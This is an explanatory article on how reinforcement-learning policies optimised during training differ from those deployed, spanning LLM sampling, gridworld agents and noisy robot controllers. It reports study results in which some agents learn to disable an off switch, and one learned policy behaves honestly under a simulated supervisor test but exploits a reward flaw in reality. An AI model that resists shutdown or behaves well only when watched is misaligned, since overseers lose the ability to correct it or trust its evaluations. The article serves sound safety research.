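# When the policy optimised in reinforcement learning differs from the policy deployed

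## Training policy, sampler and deployed policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (its weights) to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and image generators, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The finished system often chooses its actions differently from how it chose them during training. A language model may generate its training answers with much more randomness than its answers to users, or answer users on faster, less precise software. It is then unclear whether preferences learned under one way of choosing actions carry over to the other, and whether the results of a safety test run under one hold for the other.

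A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action, usually a probability distribution over the possible actions given the situation so far. For a language model the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. A rollout is one complete attempt made during training: a finished game, answer or image. The reward R is the score of that attempt. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, use a very simple one, 1 for a correct and well-formatted answer and 0 for anything else. Since a random policy can earn 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next, training aims at the average. The expected reward of a policy π is

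$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)],$$

where x is a prompt and y an answer that π generates for it. With rewards of 0 and 1, J is simply the share of answers that are correct.

### One set of weights, many policies

A trained network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the sampler, uses the scores to choose one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The usual conversion to probabilities raises e to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their sum, 19.125. The table shows these probabilities and those that other samplers produce from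 the same scores. The rows for the three temperatures are Hydari and Iqbal's; the others are calculated from their scores.

| Sampler | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
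| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

Temperature is a number T that divides every score before the conversion to probabilities. Halving it squares the ratio between any two probabilities. At temperature 1, looking up the order is about 3.2 times as probable as escalating, and at 0.5 it is about 10 times as probable. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as T goes to zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) formally describes greedy decoding as a distribution with all its mass on one token, so it is still a policy in the sense above. It does not always find the most probable answer, because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it maximises the probability of the next token only. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation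 has probability 0.5, while token B has probability 0.4 and a certain continuation. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends on an answer of probability 0.3, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.4.

Truncation means sampling only from the most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the model is more confident. In the example, looking up and escalating have a combined probability of 0.839, so a threshold of 0.9 also includes the clarifying question. Any temperature above zero leaves the denial some probability, whereas both truncated samplers in the table rule it out.

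The same weights give a different distribution over outputs for each sampler. As Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show formally in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so changing the temperature changes the distribution over answers. They sampled training answers from their models at temperature 1.0 but tested the models at 0.6, so the trained and tested policies differed. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes temperature as a setting that leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, which is right about the weights but not about the distribution of outputs that users see.

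Besides these settings, the term "sampler" covers the noise that a robot controller adds to its commands, the solver that an image generator runs, and the software and numerical precision used to compute the scores. The training policy is the distribution whose expected reward the updates are meant to raise. The deployed policy is the one that interacts with users or the world, including every part of the sampler as it actually runs.

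### The deployment gap and how far it can reach

The deployment gap is the expected reward J of the deployed policy minus that of the training policy, for the same weights. It can have either sign. Suppose that in the support example, looking up the order is the right action and earns a reward of 1, while every other action earns 0. Then J is 0.637 for training at temperature 1 and 1 for greedy deployment, so the gap is +0.363. If escalating is the right action instead, J is 0.202 in training and 0 in deployment, so the gap is −0.202.

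Liang and colleagues study the case where training and deployment run on different software. They call the same quantity the inference gap and use it to show that improving one policy does not necessarily improve the other. The deployed policy's improvement in one update equals the training policy's improvement plus the change in the gap. If an update raises the training policy's performance from 0.60 to 0.65 while the gap moves from 0 to −0.08, the deployed policy's performance drops from 0.60 to 0.57, but a developer who watches only the training curve sees an improvement.

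How large can the gap be? The standard yardstick is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q over answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It also equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$|J(\text{deployed}) - J(\text{training})| \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{deployed}, \text{training}).$$

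The limit holds because changing one distribution into the other means moving probability from some answers to others. The total amount moved is the total variation distance, and each unit moved can change the expected reward by at most 1. The support example reaches this limit when only looking up the order is rewarded, because switching from temperature 1 to greedy decoding moves 0.363 of the probability and the gap in expected reward is also 0.363.

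An answer is a long chain of such choices. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove, as one step of a longer argument, that each further token adds at most its own expected distance to the total:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{whole answers}) \le \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\text{token } t)\big],$$

with the expectation taken over the partial answers that one of the two policies produces. To see why, let two policies generate an answer side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. While the texts agree, the chance that they part at the next token is the distance between the two next-token distributions at that point. The chance that they have parted at all by the end cannot exceed the sum of those chances.

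This sum quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. If the distance is 0.0001 per token, the two distributions share 99.99% of their probability at every step. Over 10,000 tokens, however, the sum reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take, so the bound excludes nothing. Answers of that length are ordinary. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 10,178 tokens for a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, across five sets of mathematics problems, and 17,418 on one of the harder sets. A tighter bound helps only a little. If the per-token distance never exceeds 0.0001, matched draws produce the same 10,000 tokens with a probability of at least 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37, so the total distance is at most about 0.63. If the per-token limit is 0.001, the total distance is at most about 0.99995.

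Deliberate changes of sampler are much bigger than this. In the support example, going from temperature 1 to 0.5 moves 0.232 of the probability in a single token, so five such tokens bring the sum above 1, the maximum possible distance. The same change moves far less when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Unintended changes of policy can also add up. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates a distance of 0.586 between the 500-token outputs of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, running identical weights of a small model on one prompt. By the inequality above, the average per-token distance must have been at least about 0.0012.

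The gap can be small even when the bound is empty. If two policies word every proof differently but get the same proofs right, the distance between them is near 1 and the gap is zero. For long answers, the bound no longer guarantees a small gap, so finding the gap requires measuring it under the deployed sampler.

### Rare harms

When the distance is small, the bound keeps the average reward nearly unchanged but still allows a large relative change in the rate of rare events. Suppose the distance between the two distributions over whole answers is 0.01, far below the figures just given. If the training policy earns an average reward of 0.80, the deployed policy earns between 0.79 and 0.81, which is close enough for most purposes. Now suppose testers measured harmful answers under the training policy at 1 in 10,000. The probability of a harmful answer may also differ by up to 0.01, so the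 deployed rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.0101, about a hundred times the measured rate.

The change would also be hard to notice from outside. Price and colleagues point out that at a distance of 0.01, matched draws from the two systems can be identical 99% of the time. By their error formula, the best possible detector would be wrong 49.5% of the time when identifying which system produced a single output.

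The 1% is a worst case because it requires nearly all of the moved probability to land on harmful answers, and samplers have no particular tendency to move it there. But samplers do move probability systematically towards or away from common tokens, which changes how often a harm occurs if it is rare because it depends on an improbable token. If denying the request is the harmful act in the support example, a test at temperature 0.5 finds it about once in 1,300 tries, while deployment at temperature 1 produces it about once in 52. A greedy test never finds it. The error can also go in the opposite direction, since greedy decoding always chooses a harmful action if it is the most probable one.

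To guarantee that a rate of 1 in 10,000 at most doubles, the distance between whole answers would have to be 0.0001 or less. Showing this for a 10,000-token answer by summing over tokens would require an average distance of at most one hundred-millionth per token. An average can also hide a large difference in a rare context. Li and colleagues construct two policies that disagree sharply in one context and agree everywhere else. As that context becomes rarer, the total divergence between the policies shrinks towards zero, but their disagreement within the context does not shrink. The same applies to a prompt that very few users send and only one of the policies handles safely.

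Formal guarantees also depend on the decoding settings. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that computes proven bounds on the probabilities of a language model's outputs, and cautions that the bounds apply to the distribution defined by those settings. The same is true of results from sampling tests, though reports of these tests may omit the settings.

### Why developers accept the difference

Training needs randomness because an algorithm can only reinforce behaviour the policy has produced. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, generates several answers to the same prompt and credits each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's mean. With greedy decoding, all the answers would be the same, so every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

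*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, with the weights held fixed, on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Lower temperatures raised the share of tasks solved on a single attempt but reduced the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. Single-attempt success matters to a developer serving customers, because users generally want one good answer reliably. A developer still looking for new solutions cares more about success across many attempts. Greedy decoding is also attractive because its output is repeatable, although Hydari and Iqbal warn that it can make text repetitive.

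Much of the remaining difference comes from efforts to serve the model efficiently. Training software has to compute updates accurately, while serving software has to produce tokens quickly for many users at once. Operators therefore batch requests, use specialised numerical routines or store the weights with fewer bits. Price and colleagues observe that some of these techniques introduce approximation errors by design, in return for efficiency.

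Generating the training answers with the deployment sampler, without also changing the update rule, brings the mismatch into training itself. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the rollout temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 or 0.3, the answers became far too short and accuracy fell, in some runs to the point of collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5 the training loss kept rising. They attribute this to the update rule, which still computed probabilities at temperature 1, so the rollouts no longer came from the policy being adjusted. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds the same problem in its analysis of temperature sampling, where the estimated updates can become very noisy far from temperature 1. Removing the mismatch would mean using the deployed sampler's probabilities in the update as well. That would not work for greedy decoding, because it gives every token a probability of 0 or 1 and the update would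 have nothing to adjust.

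## Grid-world agents that learn with random exploration

GRPO cannot train a greedy policy directly, but some older algorithms can estimate the reward a greedy policy would collect while the agent moves partly at random. They do this by learning a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then continues from there. SARSA and Q-learning, the two standard algorithms that learn such values, differ in one term of their update rule. On a small grid, this difference leads them to learn different routes, and the route that scores better during training scores worse once the random moves stop.

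### Cliff walking

The textbook task uses a grid 4 rows high and 12 columns wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. In the version that *Numerical Computing with Python* reproduces, the agent loses 1 point for each move, or 100 if it steps into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. During training the agent explores epsilon-greedily, picking one of the four directions at random with probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest value. At ε = 0.1 it takes the highest-valued action 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time.

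Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The two algorithms then adjust their estimate as follows:

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here α is the step size and γ, which is 1 in this task, is the discount on later rewards. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent takes next, whether greedy or exploratory, so the learned values depend on the exploration policy, as the textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* notes. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent then takes a different one. SARSA is called on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy that generates its data, including the exploration. Q-learning is called off-policy because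 it estimates the value of the greedy policy from data generated by a noisier one.

In a cell on the cliff edge, five moves from the goal, the correct noise-free values are −5 for moving right, −7 for moving up or left, and −113 for stepping off the cliff, which incurs a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start, 13 moves from the goal. If the agent already has these values, Q-learning passes −5 back to the previous cell. SARSA passes back the value of the agent's next action, which averages 0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113), or −7.8. A similar loss recurs on all ten cells above the cliff, while a detour adds only two or four moves.

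| Route | Moves | Return, exploration off | Return, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the cliff edge | 13 | −13 | about −52 |
| One row further up | 15 | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

The last column gives calculated values for fixed routes, assuming the agent heads straight back to its route after a random move. The edge route scores badly because about 22% of crossings include a step off the cliff. In the usual demonstration, Q-learning learns the edge route and SARSA learns the one along the top. SARSA then scores about 30 points more per episode than Q-learning during training, but 4 points less with exploration off.

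The policy SARSA optimises includes the exploration noise, so its deployment gap on the top route is about +5. Q-learning optimises the greedy policy, which is also the one deployed, so its gap is zero even though its rewards during training are far lower. A developer who chose by training curve would therefore pick the wrong algorithm for a noise-free deployment. In lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, one question Machado raises about using Q-learning is whether the area under the learning curve matters or just the final policy.

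Both algorithms converge on the edge route if exploration fades to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action in every state. By the same calculation, however, the edge route becomes better than the 15-move detour only when ε falls below about 0.008, so SARSA would still favour the detour if ε ended at 0.01.

### Whisky and gold

In cliff walking, the noise is a training device that the developer can remove. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which the agent's own action changes the amount of noise. A gold coin is worth 50 points and ends the episode, and each move subtracts 1 point. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode, so the agent takes its preferred action only 32.5% of the time. The agent can observe whether it has drunk. The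 intended behaviour is to walk around the flask.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, with an exploration rate fixed at 0.2 until the agent drank the whisky. Rainbow learned to drink, which reduced its reward. With SARSA's update in place of its own and nothing else changed, it learned to avoid the whisky. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking appears to add 5 points with no downside. SARSA's value for that state includes the effect of the random moves that drinking causes.

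Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several real steps before using its value estimates. The steps after the first contain the agent's random moves, which affect the values it learns and make the algorithm partly on-policy. Leike and colleagues limited Rainbow to a single step because, with three, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

If the noise persists in deployment, as the designers intended, SARSA's policy of avoiding the whisky is better. If the deployment software turned off all random moves, including those caused by drinking, the whisky would be worth 5 points and Q-learning's policy of drinking it would be correct.

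Q-learning does not always ignore noise, however. In another of the paper's environments, the agent chooses between two boxes while an adversary puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to choose. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random move carried it left or right, in effect using exploration to randomise its choice. This worked reasonably well until ε approached 0.01, when the policy became almost deterministic and did poorly. The usual guarantees for Q-learning assume that outcomes depend only on the observed state and the action, but this adversary responds to the agent's past choices.

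More recent work gives the whisky task to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits it along with other gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the flask to its agent only as an "item" worth 5 points and doesn't mention random moves, so that the agent has to discover the danger from experience. Without the neutral label, a language model could guess the effect of whisky from its name.

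### When something else changes the agent's actions

Exploration noise can make an agent carry out a different action from the one it selected, and so can a human supervisor. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Fetching is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers value fetching more. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable its off switch.

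Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as an event in the environment. In state s, the agent follows

$$\theta\, I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where π is its own policy, π with the subscript INT is the policy that the supervisor imposes (stop moving, for instance), I(s) says how strongly the state calls for an interruption, and θ caps the probability of one. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if no interruption were ever to happen again.

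Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property if interruptions leave enough room for exploration, which they ensure by letting θ approach 1 slowly during training. SARSA lacks the property because it learns the value of the interrupted policy. They fix this by drawing a′ in the update from the agent's own policy, even when the supervisor has imposed a different action. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be fixed as easily. They also note that an agent should sometimes take interruptions into account. For example, a robot that stops every night at 2 a.m. should prepare for it.

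In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building advanced agents that let their creators correct mistakes in their design. Safe interruptibility covers only what the agent learns from being interrupted.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised the framework. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, specifies states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their modified-action version adds a function

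$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. With no modification this is simply π(a | s). For epsilon-greedy noise over four actions it is (1 − ε)π(a | s) + ε/4. The same function can describe a damaged motor, a compressed network or a rule that deletes forbidden actions and rescales the rest, which is also how top-k truncation works.

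The usual training objectives all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but they lead to different policies once something modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, including two versions of SARSA, on an off-switch task and a smaller whisky task. In the off-switch task, which also comes from Leike and colleagues, a supervisor may stop the agent in a corridor unless the agent first takes a longer path to press a button that disables the switch.

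| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | Next action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Next action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of each whole policy | Yes | No |

Q-learning ignores the modifications because the equation it solves doesn't include P_A. Modifications affect which states and actions the agent experiences, but not the value it eventually assigns to each. Virtual SARSA also ignores them if its own exploration fades out, because its update uses the action the agent would have taken without the modification. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn more reward, so modifications that affect the reward also affect the learned policy. Empirical SARSA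 takes account of modifications at later steps but picks its current action as if that action were certain to be carried out.

Leike and colleagues attributed the whisky result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still drinks the whisky. The result depends on whether the value in the update reflects the modified actions. In cliff walking with a constant ε, however, virtual SARSA would take the detour like ordinary SARSA, because the random actions there are part of the agent's own policy.

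None of the four algorithms behaves as intended in both tasks, since an agent should ignore the off switch but take account of the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can sometimes get the intended behaviour in both by choosing which action the training program records. If it records the action carried out, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it records the action the agent selected, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and would learn to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues had to change their code because Rainbow was indifferent to the off switch only when it learned from the action that the interruption imposed.

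The algorithm and the recorded action together determine whether the agent treats noise as part of the world, and therefore what it prefers once the noise is gone. An agent that learned to allow for noise will keep avoiding a cliff edge that is now safe, while one that learned to ignore noise needs no adjustment when the noise stops but will misjudge any that remains. The same applies when developers remove a supervisor after training.

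Langlois and Everitt tested supervision more directly with a task that has a flawed reward. An agent can do a job honestly or exploit the flaw, which earn 0 and 1 points respectively in simulation, and 2 and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3 points. Q-learning and virtual SARSA agents tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical SARSA agents learned to stay in simulation and exploit the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

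These failures call for different precautions in a safety evaluation. The policy from evolution strategies passes the simulated test, so passing doesn't show how it will behave in reality. The Q-learning policy visibly fails the test, and Langlois and Everitt argue that this makes it preferable despite its low reward, because the overseer can see that the reward is wrong. But without a supervisor to abort its real actions, the Q-learning policy would exploit the flaw every time it reached the real task.

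An agent that ignores modifications is easier to control but earns less reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which recasts the model as a causal graph, likewise notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what may override its decisions.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm and a forerunner of GRPO, fits neither pattern. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and modified the agent so that it carried out its least-favoured actions most often. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always selected the best action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action, so the modified agent usually carried out the best one, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than Q-learning and SARSA, which ignored the modification.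 Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

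## Controllers trained with action noise and run without it

Epsilon-greedy agents choose from a short list of moves, but robots and industrial plants take real-valued commands, such as the torque on a joint. An algorithm can explore these commands by adding a small amount of random noise to each one. Developers usually stop adding the noise after training.

Many algorithms for such tasks learn a Gaussian policy. In state s a network outputs a mean command μ(s), and the controller carries out

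$$a = \mu(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a fresh draw at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), two standard algorithms, learn policies of this kind. The random draw is part of the policy, so they explore without any external mechanism, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns μ alone, and such policies usually need noise from outside during training, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At deployment, developers commonly run the mean command μ(s) in either case.

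Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that training a controller with action noise and running it without is common enough to appear in software libraries and benchmarks. They say the noise is removed because controllers that act randomly are typically not reliable, safe or traceable enough for self-driving cars or industrial plants.

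Like Q-learning, DDPG estimates the return of continuing without noise, so its deployment gap is zero. PPO resembles SARSA because its updates raise the return of the noisy policy.

Zimmer and Weng (2019), in *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies*, found that PPO's policies scored higher on simulated robots when they used the mean command than when they sampled commands. They made the comparison only to check that removing the noise would not put PPO at a disadvantage when they tested it against algorithms that learn deterministic policies. Even so, when PPO fell short of published results on a simulated humanoid, they listed the removal of noise among the possible causes.

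### What averaging over noise does to the return

Montenegro and colleagues treat the noisy controller as an average of noise-free ones. Let θ be the network's parameters, J_D(θ) the expected return of the controller without noise, and J_A(θ) its expected return with noise. Suppose someone draws all the noise for a task of T steps in advance. A controller that adds exactly those amounts is no longer random, although its rule changes from step to step. Averaging its return over all possible draws gives the return of the noisy controller:

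$$J_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_0,\dots,\varepsilon_{T-1}}\big[J_D(\mu_\theta+\varepsilon_0,\ \dots,\ \mu_\theta+\varepsilon_{T-1})\big].$$

Training raises J_A, users get J_D, and the deployment gap is J_D − J_A.

In a task with one step and one command, averaging simply blurs the reward curve. If the curve is smooth and the noise small, then

$$J_A(a) \approx J_D(a) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,J_D''(a).$$

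The second derivative of the return is negative near a local maximum, so removing the noise there raises the return. A trained controller is normally near a local maximum, so the gap is usually positive, like the one Zimmer and Weng found.

Blurring can also change which commands earn the highest reward. Suppose the reward has a narrow peak, where commands within 0.1 of the centre earn 1, and a plateau centred three units away, where commands within 1 of the centre earn 0.8. All other commands earn 0. The table gives the average reward for aiming at each centre.

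| Noise σ | Aiming at the peak | Aiming at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

With σ = 0.5, a command aimed at the peak lands on it only 16% of the time, so training picks the plateau. It would pick the peak only if σ were below about 0.08. Removing the noise after training at σ = 0.5 raises the return from 0.76 to 0.80. A developer who compares these two returns sees a small improvement, but can't tell from them that aiming at the peak would now give a return of 1.

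Whether giving up the peak is a mistake depends on the hardware. If the real motors follow commands with errors of standard deviation 0.1, the peak yields 0.68 in use, so the plateau is the right choice.

### How large the loss can be

The total variation bound that limits the gap for language models is uninformative here because the distance between the two policies is always 1. A Gaussian policy gives any single command a probability of zero, including the mean command, which the deployed policy always outputs. Montenegro and colleagues instead use the size of the change in the command, which requires an assumption about how sharply the return can respond to a small change.

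The assumption is a Lipschitz condition. A function f of one variable is Lipschitz with constant L if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

for all x and y, which means that its graph is never steeper than L. For a controller that acts over many steps, the condition becomes

$$|J_D(\mu)-J_D(\mu')| \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_t\,\sup_s \lVert \mu_t(s)-\mu'_t(s)\rVert .$$

μ and μ′ are two deterministic controllers whose rules may differ at each step t. The supremum is the largest difference between their commands in any state, and L_t limits how much the total return can change per unit of difference at step t. L is the sum of the L_t.

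Under this condition, for every θ,

$$|J_D(\theta)-J_A(\theta)| \le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

where d is the number of components in a command, for example 17 for Zimmer and Weng's humanoid. The noise must average zero, and its expected squared length may be at most dσ². Its average length is then at most √d·σ. Each unit of length at step t changes the return by at most L_t, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

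The developer also wants to know how far the deployed controller falls short of the best noise-free one. Let θ* be the best parameters without noise and θ_A the best parameters with noise. Adding noise to θ* costs at most L√d·σ. Under noise, θ_A does at least as well as θ*. Removing the noise from θ_A costs at most another L√d·σ. Hence

$$J_D(\theta^*)-J_D(\theta_A) \le 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma .$$

The peak and plateau show how much the first bound depends on L. If their sides are vertical, the reward jumps and no finite L exists. If the sides of the peak instead climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, L is 100 and the first bound is 50, even though the reward never exceeds 1.

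Long tasks also make L large. If rewards lie between −R and R, Montenegro and colleagues show that L is at most

$$\frac{L_p R}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. L_r limits how steeply the reward depends on the command, and L_p does the same for the logarithm of the probability density of the next state. With γ = 0.99 and the other three constants equal to 1, the formula gives 10,100. For a single command and σ = 0.5, the gap could then be as large as 5,050, although returns in this task lie between −100 and 100. The bound excludes nothing until σ is below about 0.02. A simulator in which state and command fix the next state exactly has no such density, so there the Lipschitz condition on the return has to be assumed directly.

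A better proof could not remove the dependence on σ, because Montenegro and colleagues give an example in which the loss is at least 0.28·L√d·σ. The reward in their example rises with slope L to a peak, then falls with slope L/2. If L = 1, for instance, the reward rises from 0 at a = −1 to 1 at a = 0 and returns to 0 at a = 2. If the noise is uniform with standard deviation 0.5, it ranges from −0.87 to 0.87.

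| Mean command | Return with noise | Return without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (top of the tent) | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Errors caused by noise lose more reward on the steep side, so training moves the mean command 0.29 towards the gentle side, just as SARSA keeps away from the cliff edge. When the noise is turned off, the controller keeps this offset and earns 0.14 less than it could. The loss is σL/(2√3), or about 0.289·Lσ, which gives the constant 0.28. The worst possible loss therefore grows in proportion to σ, with a constant between 0.28 and 2.

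### Less noise, more samples

Training with very little noise makes the optimised policy closer to the deployed one, but it slows learning. Policy-gradient algorithms work out which way to move the mean command by comparing the returns of slightly different commands. When the commands differ less, the effect of those differences is harder to separate from chance.

Montenegro and colleagues calculate how many rollouts GPOMDP, a refinement of REINFORCE, needs to come within e of the best return when σ stays fixed throughout training. The number grows as 1/(σ⁴e³), or as 1/(σ²e³) if the task is also smooth, so halving the noise multiplies the rollouts by 16 or 4. Even then, an error of up to 3L√d·σ remains after the noise is removed. Choosing σ in proportion to e eliminates this error, but the number of rollouts then grows as 1/e⁷ or 1/e⁵. Halving the target error takes 128 or 32 times as many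 rollouts, compared with 8 times at fixed noise. The researchers present the result as proof that convergence to the best deterministic policy is possible and warn against using it as a recipe for setting σ.

The calculation also assumes that wherever the return has almost no slope, it is within some margin β of the best. The peak and plateau break this assumption for any small β. With little noise, the return has no slope in the middle of the plateau, although a controller there earns 0.2 less than at the peak. Reducing σ below 0.08 makes the peak the better target, but a controller that starts on the plateau may never reach it.

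Montenegro and colleagues trained linear controllers for three simulated robots with noise variances of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, using 2,000 updates of 100 rollouts each. The difference between the returns with and without noise grew with the variance. But the controllers that performed best without noise were trained at intermediate variances, 1 for Swimmer and 10 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, so choosing the variance with the smallest difference would have meant deploying a worse controller.

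They also tested PGPE, an algorithm that adds noise to the controller's weights once per rollout instead of to each command, so the controller is deterministic within each rollout. The same bounds hold, but d is now the number of weights and L is how steeply the return changes with the weights. PGPE produced the better noise-free controller on Swimmer, where the controller has fewer weights and the rollouts are longer. GPOMDP did better on the other two tasks.

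These results do not fully cover the algorithms in common use. Developers often let the algorithm learn σ along with the other parameters, and the known guarantees on the number of samples needed then no longer hold. SAC also rewards the policy for being random. Montenegro and colleagues leave such methods out, mainly because the objective in these methods is even further from the noise-free return.

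### Cost limits met only with noise

A controller often has to keep some quantity, such as energy use or the risk of collision, below a limit. Suppose commands within 0.1 of a certain value are hazardous, and that this value also earns the highest reward. The developer allows at most 20% of commands to be hazardous on average and trains with action noise of σ = 0.5. If the mean command is at the centre of the hazardous range, the noise leaves only 16% of commands inside it, so the controller meets the limit and nothing in training pushes the mean away. With the noise off, the controller issues the mean command itself, so every command is hazardous.

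This controller and a safe one perform almost equally in training. A mean command 0.15 away from the centre incurs a penalty of 0.15 with noise and none without it. Less noise would have exposed the hazard, because its average penalty exceeds 0.2 for any σ below about 0.4.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study what happens to such limits when the noise is removed. Their method, C-PG, combines reward and costs in one expression:

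$$J_0(\theta)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_i(\theta)-b_i\big)-\tfrac{\omega}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2 .$$

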